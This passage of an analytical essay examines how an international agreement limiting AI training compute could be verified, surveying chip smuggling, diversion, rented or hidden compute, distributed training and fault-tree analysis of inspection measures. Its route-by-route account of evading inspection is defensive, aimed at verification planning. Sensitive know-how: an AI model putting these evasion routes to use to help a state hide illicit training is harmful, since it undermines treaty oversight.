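Estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year. The highest prominent estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That figure depends on how the author weighted different levels of capability, and Epoch AI lists the median from the same analysis as sixteenfold.

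The next table shows what the limit of 10²⁴ operations would need to be after two years to allow no more capability than it did at the start.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Equivalent limit after two years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| Tenfold | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10²⁰ | 7 hours |

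Epoch AI's best guess is that a cluster that needed two years to train a given model would need only a week two years later. The hardware limit would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one. For this reason, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into more efficient training. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the operations needed about sevenfold by itself, and a similar discovery could make a limit obsolete with little warning.

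A hidden project might not benefit from the full rate of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI finds this plausible but points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, far fewer than the training runs that matter here. Many apparent gains also come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the usual estimates leave out the operations spent on the larger model. Only a violator who could use a strong existing model would get this saving.

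These figures are separate from the falling price of using AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge account for part of that. Developers can also lower the price by training a smaller model for longer, which raises the training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes some of these effects by looking at openly available models and adjusting for hardware prices, but it still measures the cost of running a model, not of training it. An inspectorate that used price data to set its training limits could lower them far too quickly.

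### Borrowing a method without copying the agency

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI counterpart to each, for both model development and compute. Krawec asks how complex a tool would be to build, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready. The paper discusses three examples:

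- A shared database of public information about AI, like the one IAEA analysts use for nuclear news and research, rates high because independent researchers could build it.
- Voluntary reporting by AI developers rates medium because it depends on their goodwill.
- A full list of the hardware at each data centre rates low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it.

The low rating is less discouraging than it looks, because an agreement that limited training would have to create such a body or give governments equivalent powers, which would remove the obstacle Krawec identifies. The published paper does not show whether acquisition path analysis is among the 24 tools. The main text never mentions it, and the appendix that Krawec cites for the complete mapping is missing from the version in the conference proceedings. Unlike the three examples, which are ways of collecting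 information, path analysis is used to decide which information to collect.

Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Krawec says critics of the idea usually object that the technologies differ, that nobody could enforce the rules, or that states play a different role in AI. Brundage favours such an agency but doubts that it could prevent a crisis. Other countries bombed Iran even though hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about it. Brundage also expects that inspecting the ten largest data centres would be much easier than inspecting the largest thousand.

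The objection about enforcement does not count against the analytical method, which would be equally useful to an agency that could punish nobody. The method does not require an agency, either. Allen and colleagues think experienced states such as the United States and Russia probably already do something similar for their own treaties, and the United States and China could each analyse the other's routes around an AI agreement. Daley makes a similar distinction, calling the arms-control analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win, and a government that hoped for a lasting lead in AI might not accept that.

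The differences in technology weaken some parts of the method more than others. Analysts could still list routes and look for shared steps even if chips are reusable and weights are easy to copy. Numerical scores would be less reliable, because the significant quantity and the deadline would keep changing. Secrecy could also limit the analysis from the start, since a good list of routes requires detailed knowledge of a country's chips, data centres and engineers. For weapons programmes, Allen and colleagues suggest starting with generic models to protect such information.

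## The routes to undeclared frontier training

Analysts can draw up a generic list of routes from public material alone. Nobody appears to have published a complete one for AI, so the list below is an illustration. It applies the four edge types of the Jülich graph (diversion, misuse, undeclared import and clandestine processing) to steps and measures found in proposals for AI agreements. It assumes the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty: 10²⁴ operations for a new training run and 16 H100-equivalents for an undeclared cluster. The imagined violator is a government, which has five routes:

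- undeclared work in a declared data centre;
- chips diverted from production or from declared stock;
- smuggled chips, or computing rented abroad;
- chips hidden before the agreement starts;
- training spread over many small sites.

A state could shorten any of these by starting from an existing model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the undeclared use of known AI data centres from the use of hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Inspectors can install sensors only at sites they know about, and even there the readings may be disputed. Undeclared work in a declared data centre is the only route that always uses a known site. Rented computing may use a known or an unknown site, depending on whether the host country has joined the agreement.

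### Undeclared work in a declared data centre

Using declared chips for a forbidden training run is the counterpart of misusing a declared reactor. This route has few steps because the state already has the chips, the electricity and the staff. It assigns enough of its declared chips to the run, without having to move any, leaves the run out of its reports or describes it as something else, and saves the finished weights.

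Secretly training a large model at a declared data center leaves traces inside the building. The chips exchange data constantly and draw a lot of power, and engineers have to set up the run and keep it going. If the state leaves the run out of its reports, the reported work will add up to less than the chips did. Inspectors could find the gap by comparing the reports with power readings or with records from the chips. If the state reports the run but describes it falsely, the totals may match. Inspectors would then have to rerun part of the declared work and see whether they got the same result.

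Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and four include monitoring built into the chips. Some also include hardware limits on what chips can do, or require a developer to get permission before a large training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a full set of such measures to be enough, because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the site's power cut. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious, concluding that a violator could probably get around monitoring on and near the chips until researchers make substantial progress on several technical problems. These judgements are compatible, because the first relies on cutting the power, which requires no new technology. But few governments would sign an agreement under which any unresolved doubt could close a data centre with millions of customers.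 An agreement that keeps the chips running depends on the monitoring equipment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, estimates that getting such equipment ready would take one to two years.

A lower limit on training does not by itself make this route harder to monitor, since inspectors monitor every chip at the site anyway. But more operators could break the limit, which raises the cost. Violations may also be smaller than designers had in mind. The six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are meant for uses of thousands of chips over several months, whereas 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

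### Chips diverted from production or declared stock

A state could also divert chips from the monitored system at the factory, in transit or at a declared data centre. It would then have to move them to a hidden site, install them with power and cooling, and train the model there. The first sign would be a discrepancy in the chip accounts, with deliveries below the factory's output or fewer chips at the data centre than recorded.

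Such accounts are feasible because the supply chain has other bottlenecks besides TSMC's chip factories and ASML's machines. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore check one company's records against another's. If a packaging plant received memory for 110,000 chips and reported only 100,000 finished ones, it would have to explain the difference.

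China's own chip industry is a partial exception, and American inspectors would need access to factories in China to monitor it. The industry is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

If tracking failed, the parties could halt production, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider feasible because there are so few plants. They regard a secret factory for frontier chips as infeasible today. If the limit on training fell far enough, simpler chips from a smaller factory might be enough. Even then, they argue, the factory would be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

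The harder problem may be small losses from a very large flow. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips designed for Google, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. A loss of one chip in a thousand would be negligible in ordinary accounting, but the missing chips would equal 2,000 H100s. In about six days, they could finish a training run banned under a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

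Once chips reach their buyers, inspectors depend on the buyers' inventories. That is manageable while ownership is concentrated, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Smaller owners can be harder to follow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting on a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but does not show where the chips went. Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China.

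### Smuggled chips

In the usual smuggling scheme, a front company buys chips in a country where it can legally do so and ships them on, often through several other countries. A broker then sells them to the final user. A state that wanted the chips for secret training would still have to install them at a hidden site.

Traders already smuggle advanced AI chips into China to get around US export controls in place since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that they had smuggled in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

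Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways and combined the results. The diversion estimate starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that court cases and news investigations allege were diverted from legitimate supply. It then adjusts for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent. If every allegation were accurate, a rate of 25 per cent would imply a total of 1.1 million, and a rate of 80 per cent about 350,000. After the adjustments, the median estimate is about 530,000. The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, and its median is about 700,000.

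Epoch AI based the detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This resembles the analogy approach to hidden nuclear plants and has the same weakness, because nobody knows whether chip smugglers are as easy to catch as tax evaders. The two estimates roughly agree, but this only mildly supports either one, because they share some of the same cases and an exaggerated news report could inflate both.

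Known cases show which traces smuggling leaves. Customs records can differ between countries. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia. A buyer's location can also be misleading. In November, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported an investigation's finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

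The value of a smuggling scheme can be a poor guide to how many chips arrived. A Texas company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, its owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. That would be roughly 5,000 chips at the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China.

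Even a modest smuggling scheme could matter under a strict agreement. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the alleged illegal sale of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is 1,040 chips, each faster than an H100. Together they could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in less than 12 days.

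These cases are mainly useful as evidence about record-keeping, because they show that very large numbers of chips can change hands before anyone outside the trade knows who has them. They are not direct evidence about secret training by a government. The traders wanted money, and Chinese law does not forbid the resale of chips that the United States has restricted. Under an agreement, China would have promised to prevent such sales, and many companies with smuggled chips might declare them if they no longer had a reason to hide them.

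### Computing rented abroad

A state could avoid importing chips by renting them in another country, perhaps through an intermediary, training the model there and bringing home only the weights. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such rentals because US rules generally permit Chinese customers to use chips located outside China, subject to some restrictions on users and purposes. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* roughly estimates that 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent.

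If the host country has joined the agreement, its data centres are already under inspection, and the forbidden run is undeclared work at a known site, but the host government may also have been deceived. Cloud companies would hold the main evidence in their records of customer identities, payments and use. If the host has not joined, inspectors may have no access to the site.

The proposals contain few measures against this route. Only two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten examined require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, and only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

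### Chips hidden before the agreement starts

A government that expected an agreement could lawfully buy chips beforehand, leave them out of its declaration and use them later at a hidden site. Perfect tracking of new chips would not affect this route. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with such tracking, inspectors would need to find hidden capacity only once, when the agreement took effect. Whether this route works therefore depends on how complete the baseline inventory taken at that point is, and an inventory based on public information would be rather incomplete.

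Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 per cent, can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

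The figures probably refer to H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI's ownership data measures computing capacity. In April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a mistake in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly the entire quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained. Inspectors who compiled a baseline inventory from similar records could search for nonexistent chips or miss real ones.

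Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million, although it looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources.

### How small a hidden site can be

Every route that uses undeclared chips needs a site to run them. Koopmanschap and Barten examine the size at which each method of finding such a site stops working, which they call its enforcement breaking point. Satellite images reveal unconcealed sites above about 10 megawatts mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. This combination is unusual, since only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger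 ones.

Smaller sites look ordinary, as the next table shows. Its last column, which extends the draft treaty's calculation, gives the largest training run each site could finish in about four months.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power | Operations in about four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 10²⁶ |
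| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10²⁴ |

Electricity records have a similar limitation. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. At 0.1 megawatts, a site resembles millions of mid-sized commercial customers. If inspectors screened a million of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have 1,000 innocent sites to visit. Unlike satellites, electricity records would also require cooperation from utilities, and aircraft would need permission to fly over the country.

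The training limit in an agreement largely determines whether inspectors can expect to find a hidden site. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a set number of operations: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A state would need about 100,000 H100s to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in four months, and a site of that size is difficult to hide. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 100 H100s over the same period. On paper, a lower limit prevents more of the dangerous training, but it is much harder to verify, at least against hidden sites.

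Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity will be the first of the inspectors' main tasks to fail. Two of the eight proposals include no measure for finding hidden capacity. Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal a site even if it has no visible cooling towers, but a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

### How many chips a secret project could have

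The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed public attempt to plan for a hidden programme. Its Plan A recommends that the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and raise AI capabilities together. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped with the writing of *AI 2040*, the project's forecasters estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, similarly report that about 99 per cent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare.

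Koopmanschap and Barten's 78 per cent is much lower than these figures, but it counts only the capacity that public information ties to a named owner. The AI Futures Project assumes that governments can demand customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC and use them to find the chips. Nvidia could easily trace some of the capacity that outsiders cannot. The project's estimate is also a forecast of how well the two governments would carry out a plan that neither has adopted.

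The forecasters also estimated, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's capacity if it began a year before the deal. This assumes that the United States carried out its side competently but obtained no unambiguous evidence of the violation. The forecasters therefore expect the hidden share to be smaller than the 1.5 per cent left over from the headline figure, which is close to a bad case.

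Their median estimate for a secret project is nonetheless about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained. The estimates differ mainly because of growth. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million, while the Plan A scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The table applies the same percentages to both totals.

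| Hidden share | Out of 20.2 million H100-equivalents | Out of 200 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.75% | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 22% (no owner traced from public information) | 4.5 million | 44 million |

A median of 1.5 million is thus compatible with very good tracing. The figure also does not account for detection, so it is an estimate of how many chips a project might gather, not how many it could use for years undetected. If larger projects are easier to catch, the ones that survive will tend to be smaller. In one branch of the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The forecasters disagreed about this part of the plan and still regard it as very uncertain.

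Whether such a project is tolerable depends on the agreement's purpose. In Plan A, the inspected data centres keep advancing, so a project with less than 1 per cent of the world's chips falls further behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The draft treaty instead sets a fixed limit, which 1.5 million H100s could break within minutes, regardless of how advanced other projects are. Tracing 98.5 per cent of chips might therefore be enough for Plan A but clearly inadequate for the treaty.

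Plan A's argument has a weak point, because better training methods could leak from the open projects to the secret one. The plan therefore favors progress through more chips, which are harder to pass on than ideas. A secret team might also rediscover methods that the agreement restricts.

### Training spread over many small sites

In distributed training, separate groups of chips train the same model. Each group processes different examples, calculates how the model's numbers should change, and shares the result with the others over a network. Developers normally keep the chips in one building because they can exchange results much faster there. A state that accepted slower training could use many small sites, each with too few chips to require a declaration. It would still have to get the chips by one of the other routes, then install and maintain equipment at every site.

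The draft treaty already counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together. But inspectors who found a single small site might have no evidence that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a researcher tried to measure this weakness by reviewing published experiments and building a simulator to predict how well such a network would train a model at scales nobody has tried.

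The researcher proposed limiting memory as well as computing speed. A site would have to be declared if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips are slower than an H100 but have as much memory, so a limit on speed alone allows more of them at each site. In the simulations, adding the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and meant that five times as many sites were needed.

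Such a network would have tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI considers long-term secrecy highly unlikely. It expects inspectors to discover the network through whistleblowers, the initial search for chips, or challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects a violation.

That conclusion is plausible for a frontier-scale model, but it does not apply to the smallest banned run. A hundred H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ operations in four months, and at 16 to a site they would occupy only seven sites. The real number would be higher because distributed training wastes some capacity, but it might still be dozens rather than tens of thousands. With so few sites and technicians, a whistleblower would be much less likely. The conclusion also depends on a simulation that extrapolates from smaller experiments, so a better method of distributed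 training could change it.

### Starting from an existing model

A state that begins with a trained model can skip the most expensive part of training. It might use an older model of its own, one that a developer has published, or one it has stolen. It would then train that model further by any of the five routes.

The draft treaty sets a lower limit for further training, so a cluster could complete a banned run of that kind in a tenth of the time it would need for a banned run that trains a new model. This matters most for hidden or scattered chips, where computing capacity is scarce and a longer run is more likely to be discovered. It matters less in a large declared data centre, which could finish either run quickly.

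Of the four proposals that limit training, only the draft treaty sets a numerical limit on further training of existing models. Another requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, regardless of how much computing they use. The other two have no separate rule for further training, so a state could improve an advanced model under those agreements without exceeding any limit, and inspectors would have no violation to detect.

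Stealing a model would leave different traces from training one, such as an unusual transfer of data or an employee with access to files that the job does not require. The main protection is security at the data centre where the model is stored. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, by Perrigo, described a report circulated in the White House that found new US data centres vulnerable to Chinese spying. In Plan A, secure data centres would have outside connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These precautions do not help with models that developers have already published.

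### The routes side by side

The table summarises the illustrative list. Real schemes could combine routes, for example by spreading smuggled chips over many small sites. Renting has its own row because it involves different steps and leaves different traces from smuggling.

| Route | Does the run use chips that inspectors know about? | Steps | Measures that could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work in a declared data centre | Yes | Assign declared chips to the run; omit or misdescribe it in reports; train; save the weights | On-site inspectors; records from chips; network and power sensors; reruns of declared work; whistleblowers |
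| Diverted chips | No | Remove chips from a factory, shipment or declared site; install them at a hidden site; train; save the weights | Factory and memory accounts; chip location registry; counts and cameras; satellite images; power records; whistleblowers |
| Smuggled chips | No | Buy through a front company; ship through other countries; install at a hidden site; train; save the weights | Sales and customs records; financial intelligence; satellite images; power records; whistleblowers |
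| Computing rented abroad | Yes, if the host country has joined | Rent capacity, perhaps through an intermediary; train; transfer the weights home | Customer identity checks; payment and usage records; monitoring at the host's data centre |
| Chips hidden before the agreement | No | Buy chips in advance; omit them from the declaration; install them at a hidden site; train; save the weights | Baseline inventory built from sales records; satellite images; power records; interviews; whistleblowers; national intelligence |
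| Many small sites | No | Obtain chips by another route; install them in small groups; connect the sites; train; save the weights | Baseline inventory; limits on speed and memory per site; challenge inspections; whistleblowers |
| Added step: an existing model | Depends on the route it shortens | Reuse, download or steal a model; train it further by any route above | Data centre security; inventory of existing models; measures for the route used |

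## How to find the layers that every route depends on

Two entries recur in the illustrative list of routes. The first is a hidden site, where a state has to install its chips whether it diverts them, smuggles them or hides them before the agreement. One method of searching for such sites could therefore cover several routes. The second is whistleblowers, who are among the possible measures on every route except computing rented abroad. One reporting programme could also cover several routes, but if inspectors rely on it and nobody comes forward, detection could weaken on many routes at once.

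### Shared steps and shared dependencies

Setting up a hidden site is a shared step, which is something the violator has to do. A shared dependency is something the inspectors need, and if it fails, they lose several measures at once.

Secret reprocessing was a shared step in the four-path illustration, and remote monitoring shows how a shared dependency can arise. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had 278 surveillance and radiation systems at 123 facilities that sent data to headquarters. A camera and a radiation detector observe different things, but if both send their data over the same connection, one fault can cut off data from both.

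Some shared steps are poor places to watch. Every route ends when the state saves the finished weights, so ranking steps by how many routes use them would put that step first, even though detection at that point is usually too late.

### Why counting routes can concentrate the risk

The number of paths an objective covers is only one of the things the IAEA considers when ranking objectives. Planners who used that number alone would always favour steps that several paths share. For example, an AI inspectorate might have to rank detecting hidden sites, losses from chip factories, false export records and gaps in the baseline inventory. It would put hidden sites first, because finding them would help against diverted, smuggled and previously hidden chips, while each of the other objectives would help mainly against one of these.

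If the inspectorate then spent its whole budget on satellite images, it would depend on them to detect all three routes. A state that learned to make a data centre look like an ordinary warehouse could use any of the routes undetected.

Spreading the money over the other objectives would not necessarily be safer. Suppose each measure has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing without the inspectors knowing. With satellite search alone, there is a 5 per cent chance that all three routes are open. With a separate measure on each route and no satellite search, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and a state that knew which route was open would need only that one.

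It would be better to keep watching for hidden sites and add a second method with different requirements, such as checking electricity records. If the two methods were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But they are not fully independent, because a small enough site can escape both. Counting routes helps planners choose a step to watch, but they need a separate analysis to find out whether their ways of watching it could fail together.

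### From measures to minimal cut sets

Engineers have the same difficulty with backup equipment, which is of little use if it fails for the same reason as the equipment it backs up. One of their standard tools is fault tree analysis, which originated in US aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated it for NASA.

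A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to avoid and works backwards through its immediate causes, which meet at junctions called gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below the gate happen, whereas any one cause is enough at an OR gate.

For an AI agreement, the event to avoid is a route being unwatched, which means that none of the measures on it is working. Analysts could find out how that might happen in three stages:

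1. List the measures on the route and join them with an AND gate, because the route is unwatched only if all of them are out of action.
2. Replace each measure with the things it needs, joined by an OR gate, because the loss of any one of them disables the measure.
3. Find the smallest combinations of failures that leave the route unwatched.

A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the unwanted event. It is minimal if removing any one failure would leave too few to cause the event. Suppose the traveller with three alarms on one phone also has a wind-up clock. A flat phone battery and a stopped clock form a minimal cut set. Adding a broken phone speaker makes a cut set that is not minimal, because the traveller would oversleep even if the speaker worked.

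Analysts have to decide how detailed to make the second stage. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise going deep enough to reveal shared supports, such as power and cooling, but usually no deeper. A single valve can have more than a hundred parts, and a tree that listed them all would be hard to interpret. An AI inspectorate should record which computer receives a sensor's readings. It might also record who made the computer, if the same company supplied other equipment, but it would rarely need to list the computer's parts.

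Measures that look different can still share a weakness. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) deals with multiple failures with the same root cause. Most safety assessments completed shortly before its publication had found that such failures contributed significantly to the risk of reactor core damage. The guide warns particularly about diverse equipment that contains identical parts.

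It also mentions a study of the Surry nuclear plant in the United States, which had three backup water lines. Electric motors drove the pumps on two and a steam turbine drove the pump on the third, so a power cut would not necessarily have stopped them all. But the analysts found that steam getting into the lines could disable all three.

The guide suggests looking for equipment that shares a design, manufacturer, location, environment, or testing and maintenance procedures. AI inspectors could check their own measures for similar overlaps. For instance, if one contractor maintained both the cameras and the power meters at a data centre, a dishonest employee of that contractor might be able to interfere with both.

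### A worked illustration

The following example is invented, although its five measures resemble ones in published proposals. It covers two routes. On the declared-centre route, a state does undeclared work in a declared data centre. On the hidden-site route, it trains a model elsewhere with chips that it diverted or had hidden before the agreement. The measures need four things:

- ***I*** is an accurate inventory of chips, beginning with the baseline inventory.
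- ***T*** is a set of trusted computers, which inspectors use to repeat declared work and analyse sensor readings.
- ***S*** is a supply of satellite images in which a hidden site would stand out.
- ***W*** is staff who know about the violation and are willing and able to report it.

| Measure | What it needs | Declared-centre route | Hidden-site route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling chip stocks with the inventory | *I* | No | Yes |
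| Re-running declared work | *I* and *T* | Yes | No |
| Sensor analysis | *I* and *T* | Yes | No |
| Satellite search | *S* | No | Yes |
| Staff reporting | *W* | Yes | Yes |

Re-running needs the inventory because inspectors would not ask for the work records of chips they did not know about. Sensor analysis needs it because inspectors compare the readings with what the listed chips should be doing, so if the list is wrong, they will expect the wrong total.

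The declared-centre route is unwatched only if re-running, sensor analysis and staff reporting are all out of action. The loss of either *I* or *T* disables both re-running and sensor analysis, and the loss of *W* disables staff reporting. In terms of failures, the route is therefore unwatched when

(*I* or *T*) and (*I* or *T*) and *W*.

The repeated bracket adds nothing, so this simplifies to

(*I* and *W*) or (*T* and *W*).

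The minimal cut sets are {*I*, *W*} and {*T*, *W*}. Although the route has three measures, two failures are enough to leave it unwatched.

On the hidden-site route, stock reconciliation needs only *I*, satellite search needs only *S*, and staff reporting needs only *W*. All three must fail, so the only minimal cut set is {*I*, *S*, *W*}. The next table also shows the result for an agreement without staff reporting.

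| Route | Minimal cut sets | Minimal cut sets without staff reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Declared-centre route | {*I*, *W*} and {*T*, *W*} | {*I*} and {*T*} |
| Hidden-site route | {*I*, *S*, *W*} | {*I*, *S*} |

The cut sets show that the declared-centre route is more fragile, which a count of measures would miss because each route has three. *I* and *W* support both routes. *W* is in every cut set, so neither route is completely unwatched as long as staff reporting works. If it fails, either a bad inventory or compromised trusted computers would be enough to hide undeclared work in a declared centre from inspectors.

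The same reasoning can identify what to protect. If *I* and *T* both hold, inspectors can re-run work at the declared centre and reconcile stocks to look for missing chips, which gives them some coverage of both routes even if the staff stay silent and the satellite images show nothing. In this example, an inspectorate that doubts its whistleblower programme should concentrate on the inventory and the trusted computers.

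Analysts need to work out the cut sets for each route separately. With satellites in place, the loss of *I* and *W* opens only the declared-centre route instead of both routes. Analysts would miss this benefit if they asked only whether any route was unwatched, because the minimal cut sets would then be {*I*, *W*} and {*T*, *W*}, neither of which includes satellites.

Each dependency also needs a single name. Suppose one team records that re-running needs "the secure cluster" and another records that sensor analysis needs "the analysis server", but these are the same machines. The software would treat them as two things and replace {*T*, *W*} with a cut set of three failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn about this error, which makes a single failure look like a double one.

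The example also treats diverted and previously hidden chips alike, although fewer layers can detect the hidden ones. If a state kept chips out of the baseline inventory, *I* has already failed for those chips, and only *S* and *W* still have to fail. At a site too small to stand out in satellite images, *S* would have failed too, leaving only *W*, which would depend on reports from a small staff. Analysts should therefore identify which layers a violator's plan already defeats before they count how many more must fail.

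Engineers often sort cut sets by size, because three independent accidents are usually less likely than two. Size is a less reliable guide when a government is trying to cause the failures, because it might prefer three easy ones to two difficult ones. An inspectorate could use size to decide which cut sets to examine first, then work out what the state would have to do to bring each one about.

### What a shared failure does to the numbers

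Cut sets show which failures matter, but even working measures sometimes miss a violation. Suppose that three measures on a route each miss it 20 per cent of the time. If they are independent, the product rule gives

β = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

so the violation escapes all three in 0.8 per cent of cases.

Now suppose that two of the measures need the trusted computers, *T*, and that *T* fails 5 per cent of the time. When *T* works, the calculation is the same as before. When it fails, only one measure is left, and that measure still misses 20 per cent of violations:

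β = 0.95 × 0.008 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0176.

The chance of missing the violation has more than doubled, to 1.76 per cent. If all three measures need the same thing, a failure leaves nothing in place:

β = 0.95 × 0.008 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0576.

The result is 5.76 per cent, about seven times the original figure.

Some of this increase comes from adding another way for each measure to fail. A measure that misses 20 per cent of violations when it works, and is out of action 5 per cent of the time, misses 24 per cent overall. If each of the three measures had its own separate 5 per cent risk, together they would miss 0.24³, or about 1.4 per cent. The rest of the increase, from 1.4 to 5.76 per cent, comes from all three measures sharing the same 5 per cent risk.

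The next table compares ways to improve the arrangement in which all three measures share a dependency. Any added measure also misses 20 per cent of violations when it works.

| Change | Chance of missing the violation |
|---|---|
| None | 5.76% |
| Add a fourth measure that needs the same thing | 5.15% |
| Improve each measure so that it misses 1% instead of 20% | 5.00% |
| Halve the dependency's failure rate to 2.5% | 3.28% |
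| Add a fourth measure that does not need it | 1.15% |

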